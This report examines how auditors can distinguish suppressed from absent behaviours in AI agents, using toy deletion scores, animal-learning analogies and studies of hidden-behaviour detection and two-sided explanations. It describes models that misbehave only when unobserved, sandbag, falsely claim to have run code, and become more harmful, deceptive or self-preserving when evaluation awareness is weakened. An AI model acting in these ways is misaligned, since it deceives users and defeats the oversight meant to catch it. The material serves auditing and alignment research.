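The agent favours deleting when its score is above zero, which requires f > 1 − E/I. This threshold is 1/3 for agent B (+8 and −12) and 0.8 for agent A (+1 and −5). Agent C (0 and −4) never favours deleting, because removing all of its inhibition only raises the score to zero.

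| Share of inhibition removed | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| A quarter | 6% | 27% | 5% |
| A third | 9% | 50% | 6% |
| Half | 18% | 88% | 12% |
| Four fifths | 50% | 99.6% | 31% |
| All | 73% | 99.97% | 50% |

Agents with equal net scores can therefore pose unequal risks, assuming that inhibition can weaken while the drive stays the same. If a long session makes the user's request and warnings fade by the same fraction f, the score becomes −4(1 − f) for all three agents, and they remain equally likely to delete the directory. In OpAL, dopamine scales the weights for and against an action separately, but an AI agent may have nothing equivalent. The best-studied case in which one side seems to weaken by itself is from animal learning experiments.

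### What remains after extinction

A rat that repeatedly hears a tone before a mild shock soon freezes when it hears the tone. If the experimenter then plays the tone many times without a shock, the rat stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction. The Rescorla-Wagner model, from 1972, explains both changes with a weight for each cue. The rat's expectation of a shock is the sum of the weights of the cues present. After each trial, the weight of every cue present changes by

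learning rate × (actual shock − expected shock)

where the actual shock is 1 or 0. If the tone is the only cue, extinction returns its weight to zero. The model then predicts that the rat will treat the tone like one it has never heard.

A rat's fear of the tone can return after extinction if time passes, if the rat is moved back to the place where it learned the fear, or if it receives a shock without the tone. Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) describe these effects in *The computational nature of memory modification*, and they regard the prediction that extinction erases the original learning as the model's main weakness.

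The objection holds only if the model leaves out the rat's surroundings, as Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) point out in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*. Suppose the tone has a weight of 1 and extinction takes place in a new room with a weight of 0. Each trial without a shock lowers both weights equally, until the tone is at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. The two now sum to zero, so the rat expects no shock and learning stops, but the tone keeps half its original weight. In another neutral room, the tone produces an expectation of 0.5, so some of the fear returns.

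Paskewitz and colleagues propose that a delay has its effect because negative weights fade over time and positive ones do not. If the room's weight shrinks from −0.5 to −0.25, the expectation in that room rises from 0 to 0.25, although nothing has strengthened the fear. This is the calculation above with f = 0.5. Fading inhibition is a possible explanation, not a measured effect, because they set the model's parameters by hand and tried only to reproduce which group of animals showed more fear.

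Inhibition from the room cannot explain every case. In one experiment, researchers extinguished two cues in two different rooms and then swapped the rooms. Both rooms should have inhibited fear, but the animals showed more fear after the swap. The model can reproduce this only with extra weights for combinations of cue and room.

Gershman and colleagues explain the return of fear differently. In their theory, the animal infers that different hidden causes were at work during training and extinction, and it learns a separate association for each. The old fear returns when the animal infers that the first cause is active again, so in this report's terms the fear is closer to untriggered than to suppressed. Both theories imply that an animal that shows no fear may still have most of what it learned.

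### Detecting an inhibitor with no visible effect

Animals can also learn to withhold a response until the right moment. When an outcome comes only at the end of a long signal, they respond little during the first part. Pavlov found that a new stimulus during this part brought out the response immediately. *Do long delay conditioned stimuli develop inhibitory properties?* explains that he called this disinhibition because he thought the new stimulus had disrupted an inhibitory process.

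Without such a disruption, inhibition is hard to see. A cue with a weight of −0.5 produces no fear, and neither does a cue with a weight of 0. The psychologist Robert Rescorla championed two tests that distinguish them, which *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* describes:

- In a summation test, the experimenter presents the supposed inhibitor together with a cue that causes fear by itself. The animal must not have met the two together before. A true inhibitor reduces the fear.
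- In a retardation test, the experimenter pairs the supposed inhibitor with a shock. The animal should learn to fear it more slowly than a neutral cue. With a learning rate of 0.3, a neutral cue's weight passes 0.5 after two shocks, while a cue that starts at −0.5 needs four.

Neither test is enough on its own. An animal also learns slowly about a cue it has often met without consequence, but *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* notes that such a cue has generally not passed a summation test. In a summation test, though, any unexpected stimulus might reduce the animal's response by distracting it.

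*Strain comparisons in inhibitory discrimination learning and novel object recognition procedures* reports that rats responded less to a supposed inhibitor than to a control stimulus in the retardation test. But in the summation test, they responded about equally whether the known cue came with the supposed inhibitor or with a new stimulus. If the summation test had used only the known cue alone for comparison, distraction by the added stimulus could have been mistaken for inhibition.

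Researchers could run a similar summation test on a language model. They would take a feature that seems to suppress deletion, activate it in an unrelated task where the model normally deletes files, and check whether deletions become rarer. They would also need to activate an unrelated feature equally strongly, for the same reason that the rat experiment needed a new stimulus.

### Revealing a drive or creating one

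Most searches for suppressed behaviour involve changing the model, which can create the behaviour the researchers are looking for. Adding 8 to agent C's score makes it delete the directory 98% of the time, but this isn't evidence that it had any drive to delete before the change.

One control is to steer with random directions of the same size. If they also bring out the behaviour, general disruption is a likely explanation. But a direction that represents deletion could produce deletion more often than random directions do, even in a model with no tendency to delete, because the steering itself adds that tendency. Removing a suspected inhibitor of the behaviour is therefore more informative than adding a direction that promotes it.

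Another control is to apply the same procedure to a model that never had the behaviour. Researchers can also compare how quickly the two models learn the behaviour, since a model that still has part of it should need less training.

### How well suppression survives further training

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour with more training, and then tested whether it came back. They studied two kinds of misbehaviour, mainly in the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B.

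The first kind of behaviour was following hints that pointed to a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test. The model trained to follow hints got a question right without the hint but switched to the wrong answer with it 70.3% of the time, but the original model already did this 26.1% of the time. The second kind came from training on insecure code, after which the model gave harmful answers to 29.5% of unrelated, open-ended questions.

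They compared several ways to suppress these behaviours. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write several answers and rewards the better ones. PEARL, their own method, extends GRPO by starting some answers partway through a bad response, so that the model learns to recover. They also tried unlearning, which makes the bad examples less probable, but it worked poorly on the hints and often made answers worse overall.

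Two kinds of later training tested whether the suppression lasted. One used the same kind of data that had produced the misbehaviour, and the other used 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. The table gives the rates of misbehaviour in GPT-OSS-20B.

| | Original model | Fine-tuning | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Following hints** | | | | |
| Before later training | 26.1% | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
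| After 2,000 examples of following hints | not reported | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| After 6,000 unrelated examples | not reported | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| **Harmful answers** | | | | |
| Before later training | 1.5% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| After 2,000 examples of insecure code | 13.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| After 18,000 examples of insecure code | 26.5% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

The rise from 3.8% to 14.8% after fine-tuning on insecure code does not show that the behaviour had been suppressed rather than absent. The original model, which had never learned the behaviour, reached 26.5% after the same fine-tuning, so the insecure code can evidently produce the behaviour in a model that lacked it.

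The suppression training probably also made the models more resistant to learning the behaviour again. A fairer control would be to give the original model the same suppression training before training it on the insecure code. If the model that had once misbehaved still learned faster, that would suggest that part of the old behaviour remained.

The unrelated examples provide better evidence of a surviving drive, because they don't teach the model to follow hints. The rate of following hints still rose from 5.9% to 11.1%, so the training probably weakened the suppression. The behaviour that returned may be the original model's ordinary tendency to follow hints rather than the stronger habit the researchers added. Harmful answers, which the original model rarely gave, did not return after unrelated training, and in the fine-tuned model they fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

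PEARL's suppression usually lasted longest, but in the smaller model Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning held up better against 2,000 examples of following hints. The rates also don't show whether PEARL weakens the drive or strengthens the inhibition. In the release calculation, a drive of 1 held back by an inhibition of 5 has a threshold of 0.8, and so does a drive of 8 held back by an inhibition of 40. If inhibition weakened by the same fraction in both, they would look equally durable, even though one drive is eight times as strong.

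### Learning speed as evidence

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use learning speed to look for hidden behaviours. They train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but allow only a small, random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should need less change to show it openly. Their measure is

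recovered elicitability = behaviour after limited training / behaviour after full training

The researchers first tested this on five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its responses, and the other always behaved well. Ten prompting techniques failed to distinguish the models in each pair. When the researchers trained 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour showed more of it than its partner in all five pairs. Neither model learned anything when they trained too few weights, and both learned the behaviour when they trained too many.

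However, the well-behaved partners had learned to give good answers to the same kinds of prompts, which may have made them slower to learn bad ones. Part of the difference could therefore come from inhibition in the partner, as in a retardation test, rather than from a drive in the other model.

A second experiment avoids this problem by using an ordinary model, Qwen3-14B, as the control. Kane and colleagues compared it with seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberately added hidden behaviours. The AuditBench models learned faster, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the trainable weights could change. The training examples only had to be on a related topic. But the researchers chose these seven partly because the models showed their behaviour more clearly than Qwen3-14B did, so the method may work less well on others.

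They also tested behaviours that nobody had added deliberately. Google's Gemma3-27b-it sometimes expresses distress after several rounds of conversation. With 15% to 25% of the weights trainable, it recovered this behaviour much more fully than two models not known for it, which makes it less likely that distress is simply easy to learn. Gemma also needed fewer trainable weights to learn distress than to learn to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence, so it is less likely that it simply learns everything quickly.

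Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that produced this behaviour, but none that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for false claims of running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

That result fits the search, but it does not prove the other two drives are absent. Safety training probably discourages angry outbursts and advice to take drugs more strongly than it discourages false claims about code. Strong inhibition could slow learning just as a missing drive would. An agent with a strong drive to delete and an even stronger prohibition might therefore pass this audit.

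Kane and colleagues do not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. An auditor also needs examples of the behaviour in advance, and a positive result does not identify the prompt that triggers it. Unlike Counterfactual Activation Potential, the method does not search for the features that suppress a behaviour, so it cannot distinguish suppressed behaviours from untriggered ones.

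### Training models to describe themselves

Auditors can ask the model about the behaviour instead of guessing it, but models often answer unreliably. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the answers with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be added to many versions of the same model. They trained it on hundreds of versions with known behaviours until each version described its own.

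They then tested the adapter on all 56 AuditBench models, which had learned not to admit their behaviour. An automated investigator, allowed ten guesses per model, correctly identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, a minimal adapter in a single layer performed 69% as well as the full one, and adding one constant vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Additions this small are unlikely to contain descriptions of many different behaviours.

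The adapter can also make models report behaviours they do not have. In one test with the adapter, two models that deliberately underperformed reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses, while models that did not underperform reported it in 15.8%. If an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is deliberately underperforming, one such report should raise it to only about 19%.

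In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) train a separate adapter for each model. They average the difference between the model's activations on its own fine-tuning data and on ordinary prompts, and use the result as a direction for the behaviour. They train the adapter to keep this direction active while the model answers general questions about itself.

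The comparison of the two approaches covered eight models. A question counted as a success if at least one of five answers described the target behaviour. The new adapters succeeded on 66% of questions on average, compared with 39% for the earlier adapter, and cut the share of responses that described a false behaviour from 59% to 29%.

The controls test whether the adapter simply creates the reports. Training with a matched random direction produced no correct reports. For a model with no hidden behaviour, the adapter mostly described a real but harmless tendency to give thorough answers, while the earlier adapter often invented quirks.

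The most convincing control tests the adapter on one model as it learns to switch to French after a secret marker. Early in training, when the model had hardly learned to do this, the adapter succeeded on at most 8% of questions. Once the model had mostly learned it, the adapter succeeded on more than half. The fine-tuning data was the same throughout, so the adapter was probably not just repeating the data.

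Even an accurate report does not show that the model is suppressing a drive. Without the marker, the model may have no inclination to write in French but still be able to describe what the marker would make it do. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Awareness of a test as an inhibitor

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. If so, this recognition suppresses misbehaviour during an audit but may be missing in real use. Anthropic investigated this in Claude Opus 4.6 by weakening the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness.

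The researchers obtained directions for evaluation awareness by comparing activations on paired prompts. For example, one prompt described an AI in a test with a simulated user, and the other described an AI in a conversation with a user. They subtracted these directions from the model's activations during a range of safety tests. As controls, they used directions from pairs of similar sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

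Weakening one of the four directions made the model mention less often that it might be in a test, and moderately increased its misbehaviour in automated audits. The model became more willing to help users with harmful requests and to follow harmful system prompts. Its attempts to gain power or preserve itself increased less, as did its unprompted deception of users. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects, so general disruption probably does not explain the increase.

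More extreme misbehaviour, however, stayed near zero in scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Flattery and help with deceiving users also stayed near zero in separate tests. The model did no better on biology questions, so there was no sign that it had been hiding its knowledge.

These near-zero rates are encouraging, but they don't prove that the drives are absent. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers used another model to interpret activations and still found frequent signs of evaluation awareness that Claude did not mention. They had weakened this possible inhibitor without removing it, and others may have remained. An agent with +8 for an action and −30 against it would still act less than 0.1% of the time after losing half its inhibition.

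Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in harmful cooperation. Claude Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in realistic use than the tests suggest. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a situation is a test. It would then do the same in real use, so this awareness would inhibit misbehaviour there too.

The experiment probably did not create the drive to cooperate, because the user messages and system prompts already contained requests for help. Researchers could decide between the two interpretations by comparing how often the model refuses harmful requests in realistic and artificial settings, without steering. If it refused equally often in both, its restraint would be less likely to depend on signs that it was being tested.

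### Recognising a harmful request and refusing it

A model may comply with a request even if it detects misuse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Safety Probes* why auditors need to measure detection and compliance separately. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before the model began its response. One probe estimated whether the request was harmful, and another estimated whether the response would be unsafe.

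When asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the model refused. The first probe scored 0.998 and the second 0.069, and both were right, because the request was harmful and the response was safe. An auditor who treated the first score as a prediction of behaviour would have raised a false alarm. Treating it as proof of restraint would also be a mistake, because a model can recognise the harm and still comply.

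The second probe predicted well whether responses were safe or unsafe, with an AUC of 0.983 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUC was still 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so the probe was doing more than detecting harmful requests. In three other models, the AUC was between 0.89 and 0.94.

However, the second probe is trained to predict the response, so like any net score it cannot distinguish a suppressed inclination to comply from an absent one. Li and colleagues also compared three ways of intervening on activations to find which directions affected behaviour. The methods gave different effect sizes in all four model families, so a probe that predicts a refusal does not identify what produced it.

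## What a reader should be shown about a decision

After measuring the contributions for and against an action, researchers still have to decide how much to include in an explanation. The developers of a medical program faced a similar choice in the 1970s, and researchers have since tested several kinds of two-sided explanation on users.

### Belief and disbelief in MYCIN

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose a treatment. It had several hundred if-then rules, most of them with a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much a finding should change belief in a hypothesis. For each hypothesis, MYCIN kept a measure of belief (MB) and a measure of disbelief (MD), both between 0 and 1. A supporting finding with a certainty factor of x raised the measure of belief to

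MB + x·(1 − MB)

Contrary findings raised MD in the same way, and the net certainty was MB − MD.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes the flaw in this method. Eight or nine supporting findings with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 bring MB to about 0.999. A single contrary finding with a factor of 0.8 then reduces the net to 0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199. More supporting findings could not raise the net above 0.2, because MB cannot exceed 1. Many of MYCIN's rules treated a condition as unmet if its certainty was below 0.2, so one contrary finding could override any number of supporting ones. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions.

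From about 1977, MYCIN used a different formula:

net = (MB − MD) / (1 − the smaller of MB and MD)

In the example, this gives 0.199/0.2 = 0.995.

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013, first published in the 1980s) shows that the new formula amounts to adding log-likelihood ratios, which is correct if the findings are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. A belief of 0.999 multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 1,000, while a disbelief of 0.8 divides them by only 5. Together they multiply the odds by 200, which corresponds to a certainty of 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. The original formula subtracted the two measures too late, after a scale that ends at 1 had removed most of this difference.

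Netting did not cause the error, since the old version kept two separate numbers and the new version, which got the right answer, stored a single running total. An analyst can safely subtract contributions to a logit because logits have no upper limit. But if the analyst first converted agent B's totals of 8 and 12 to a scale from 0 to 1 with the softmax curve, they would become 0.9997 and 0.99999, which look almost the same even though the difference of 4 makes deletion very unlikely.

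The single number is still a poor explanation in some cases. A certainty factor of 0 can mean "No information, or cancellation", according to a lecture table from the University of Texas at Austin. A doctor should order a test if there is no information, but should find out why if two strong findings disagree. Heckerman mentions a later program for diagnosing dyspepsia that explained its reasoning by listing the weight of each finding.

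### Explaining an agent by types of reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Many such agents predict the total future reward for each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues divided the reward into types that people can understand, such as fuel costs and crash penalties, and trained agents to predict each type separately. The agent adds up these predictions for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

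A reward-difference explanation compares two actions by subtracting one set of predictions from the other. Suppose a delivery robot prefers a footpath to a road. The footpath is better by 6 for collisions, 3 for damage to the parcel and 1 for noise. It is worse by 5 for time, 2 for battery use and 0.5 for mud. With many reward types, such a list becomes too long to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation:

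1. Add up the disadvantages, which here gives 7.5.
2. Take the largest advantages until their sum exceeds this total. Collisions and damage are enough, with a sum of 9.
3. Leave out the smallest of these advantages, which reduces the sum to 6.
4. Take the largest disadvantages until their sum exceeds 6. Time and battery use are enough, with a sum of 7, and they show why both advantages were necessary.

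The explanation is then that fewer collisions and less damage outweigh the extra time and battery use. It leaves out noise and mud, which don't affect the argument.

With this method, the designers choose the reward types before training and the agent itself adds up the predictions, so the totals depend much less on the analyst's choice of units. Language models do not normally predict separate types of reward when they choose a token, so an analyst has to obtain the parts another way.

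Separate predictions can be wrong even when their units are clear, but looking at them revealed errors that the sum had hidden. In a simulated moon landing, one agent predicted large positive values for the high-speed penalty, which could only be negative. The researchers traced this to the training procedure, which had amplified small early errors. In a grid world, an agent next to a treasure kept walking into a wall. Its predictions showed that it expected extra gold if it avoided ending the game. The algorithm had trained each prediction as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward, so the predictions did not describe what the agent would actually do.

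### What people learned from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), 124 people without AI training watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing the predicted rewards and penalties of each action, some saw maps of what the agent was responding to, some saw both, and some neither. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions.

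People who saw the bars gave better descriptions than people who did not, but only the group with both bars and maps did significantly better than the group with neither. The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next move. For three of the decisions, the group with both made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together.

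Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked people to work out agents' priorities in a driving game (127 participants) and in Pacman (159 participants). Reward bars improved the answers in both games. For a driving agent that valued speed somewhat more than changing lanes, participants who saw reward bars judged its priorities correctly 44% or 55% of the time, depending on which situations they saw, compared with 18% or 26% for those who watched videos. Participants who saw reward bars were hardly more confident or satisfied.

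The bars in the driving game showed only positive types of reward, so this part of the study tested whether seeing the parts of a score helps, but not whether seeing evidence both for and against an action helps. Septon and colleagues also acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, because the bars display priorities almost directly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several later projects that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation.

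### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Tim Miller proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most decision-support systems recommend an option and then justify it. Miller's "evaluative AI" need not recommend anything. It helps rule out unlikely options, then shows the user the evidence for and against whichever remaining options they choose to examine. In an example from *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a doctor examining a patient's skin sees several plausible diagnoses, including melanoma, with evidence for and against each.

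This evidence is about the patient, whereas an agent's excitatory and inhibitory contributions are about the agent, and the two can differ. For example, not knowing who owns a directory is a reason not to delete it, even if this has no effect on the agent's score. Tests of evaluative AI therefore show whether seeing both sides helps people make better decisions, but not whether it helps them understand an agent better.

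Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. A model's prediction was wrong for half the houses. The evidence was a weight for each feature of the house, again a log-likelihood ratio, which could be positive or negative.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the prediction, with the prediction hidden | Evidence for all three prices |
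|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a wrong prediction | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with a right prediction | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error in stated probabilities (Brier score) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time taken, in minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Agreement with wrong predictions fell equally in both groups that did not see the prediction, so hiding it seems to account for most of the fall. Showing the evidence for every price mainly helped people benefit from the right predictions. All three groups could see positive and negative weights, so the experiment did not compare net scores with gross ones.

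The model's high error rate also favoured methods that reduce reliance on it. If people had agreed with the model at the same rates, but it had been wrong less than about a quarter of the time, those who saw the evidence for all three prices would have made more mistakes than those who saw the prediction. For one house, all the evidence pointed to the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price.

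In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants estimated the probability that each of four people had an above-average income, based on 20 characteristics. Evidence for and against did not significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged with it only superficially.

Two experiments from 2026 help to explain the mixed results. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), 450 people reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and had to identify the law each post broke. Some had no help, some saw one suggested law with a reason, and some saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law more often than people who saw a single suggestion, and their mistakes were less serious. When the AI was right, a single suggestion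 led to faster decisions.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but recommendations made people more willing to accept a theme, as shown by a lower criterion, c. Compared with no help, c fell by 0.19 with recommendations alone, by 0.34 with recommendations and an explanation, and by 0.09, which was not statistically significant, when people explored the evidence without a recommendation.

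A lower criterion is not necessarily worse, because people without AI help were already very reluctant to accept a theme, with a c of about 1.2. The shift would matter more in police work, where a false accusation may be worse than a missed suspect. The difference between a recommendation alone and evidence alone was small, at 0.10.

These experiments suggest that two-sided evidence is most useful when the system's advice is wrong, and that it does not reliably improve decisions overall. Even when decisions improve, people may not have understood the evidence. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which highlighting words helped people detect deceptive texts more accurately, even when the highlights were random. A test of two-sided reports on agents should therefore include a group that sees shuffled contributions.

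### The costs of showing both sides

A two-sided report can take longer to read. In the experiment by Benk and Miller, people spent 48.5 seconds on each decision when they explored the evidence themselves and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation, but Le and colleagues found no significant difference in time. Minimal sufficient explanations reduce the amount of text. Putting the evidence where people are already looking also helps. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), the documents were on the same screen as the claim, and about two thirds of participants opened all of them. Kornowicz also put the evidence on the same screen, behind two buttons, so easy access does not guarantee careful reading.

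Large totals may also alarm people without good reason, though there seems to be no direct test of this. A user who sees "+8 for deleting your files" may stop trusting an agent that would have deleted them 1.8% of the time. Dividing the model more finely could have made the number even larger. One remedy is to show the usual totals for similar requests, as a blood test report shows a normal range. If an agent typically has +7 and −10 when it cleans up a disk, then +8 and −12 are not a sign that something unusual happened. The usual range could itself worry a reader, but the worry would then be about the agent's general behaviour rather than one decision.

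Readers may also interpret the numbers psychologically, taking an inhibitory total for self-restraint and an excitatory total for a wish. In the strategy game, the agent predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. One participant wrote that it "appears to be afraid of what might happen", and Anderson and colleagues called the pattern paranoia. The pattern came from training, during which the agent sometimes attacked its own side at random. Its predictions still included the resulting penalties after the random attacks had stopped.

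However, the eight people who described this error in misleading terms were also the only ones who noticed it, and all of them had seen the reward bars. A net report can also lead to misleading language, for instance if it describes a score of −4 as reluctance. Neutral labels and a list of the interventions behind each number should make misreading less likely, though this too needs testing. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose using formal models of argument so that users can challenge the evidence. Users would challenge an agent's contributions by asking to change one factor and measure the score again.

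### Two reports on the same decision

The table shows a net report and a two-sided report on agent B's decision to ask before deleting the directory. The agent, the individual contributions, the checks and the usual totals are invented. In each check, the analyst replaces part of the prompt with the corresponding text from the baseline prompt.

| | Net report | Two-sided report |
|---|---|---|
| Score | −4 | +8 and −12, net −4 |
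| Unit of measurement | Logits, deleting minus asking | Logits, deleting minus asking |
| Baseline | A prompt with a score of 0 | A prompt with a score of 0 |
| Contributions for deleting | Not given | Request to free up space +6, size of directory +2 |
| Contributions against deleting | Not given | Unknown owner −7, risk of permanent loss −5 |
| Check: replace both reasons against | Not given | Score rises to +7.6 (prediction: +8) |
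| Check: replace both reasons for | Not given | Score falls to −11.5 (prediction: −12) |
| Check: replace only the unknown owner with the user | Not given | Score rises to +2.7 (prediction: +3) |
| Usual totals for similar requests | Not given | +7 and −10 |

The checks guard against totals that merely reflect the attribution method, and readers can use the small gaps between the predictions and the results to judge how far to trust the other numbers.

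| Question | Net report | Two-sided report |
|---|---|---|
| How likely was the agent to delete the directory? | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| What if a new consideration added 3 to the score? | 27% | 27% |
| What if the user owned the directory? | No answer | 94%, according to the third check |
| What if the inhibition halved and the drive stayed the same? | No answer | About 88% |
| Was deletion suppressed or absent? | No answer | Suppressed, relative to this baseline |
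| Is the inhibition likely to weaken in a long session? | No answer | No answer without tests of long sessions |
| Did the agent want to delete the directory? | No answer | No answer |

Neither report is ideal for the user who has to reply to the agent's question. That user needs to know who owns the directory and whether there is a backup, which are facts about the directory rather than about the agent. The two-sided report is more useful to someone deciding whether the agent may delete files without asking. The third check is a warning for that person, because the agent would probably have deleted the directory if it had belonged to the user, even though the loss might still have been permanent.
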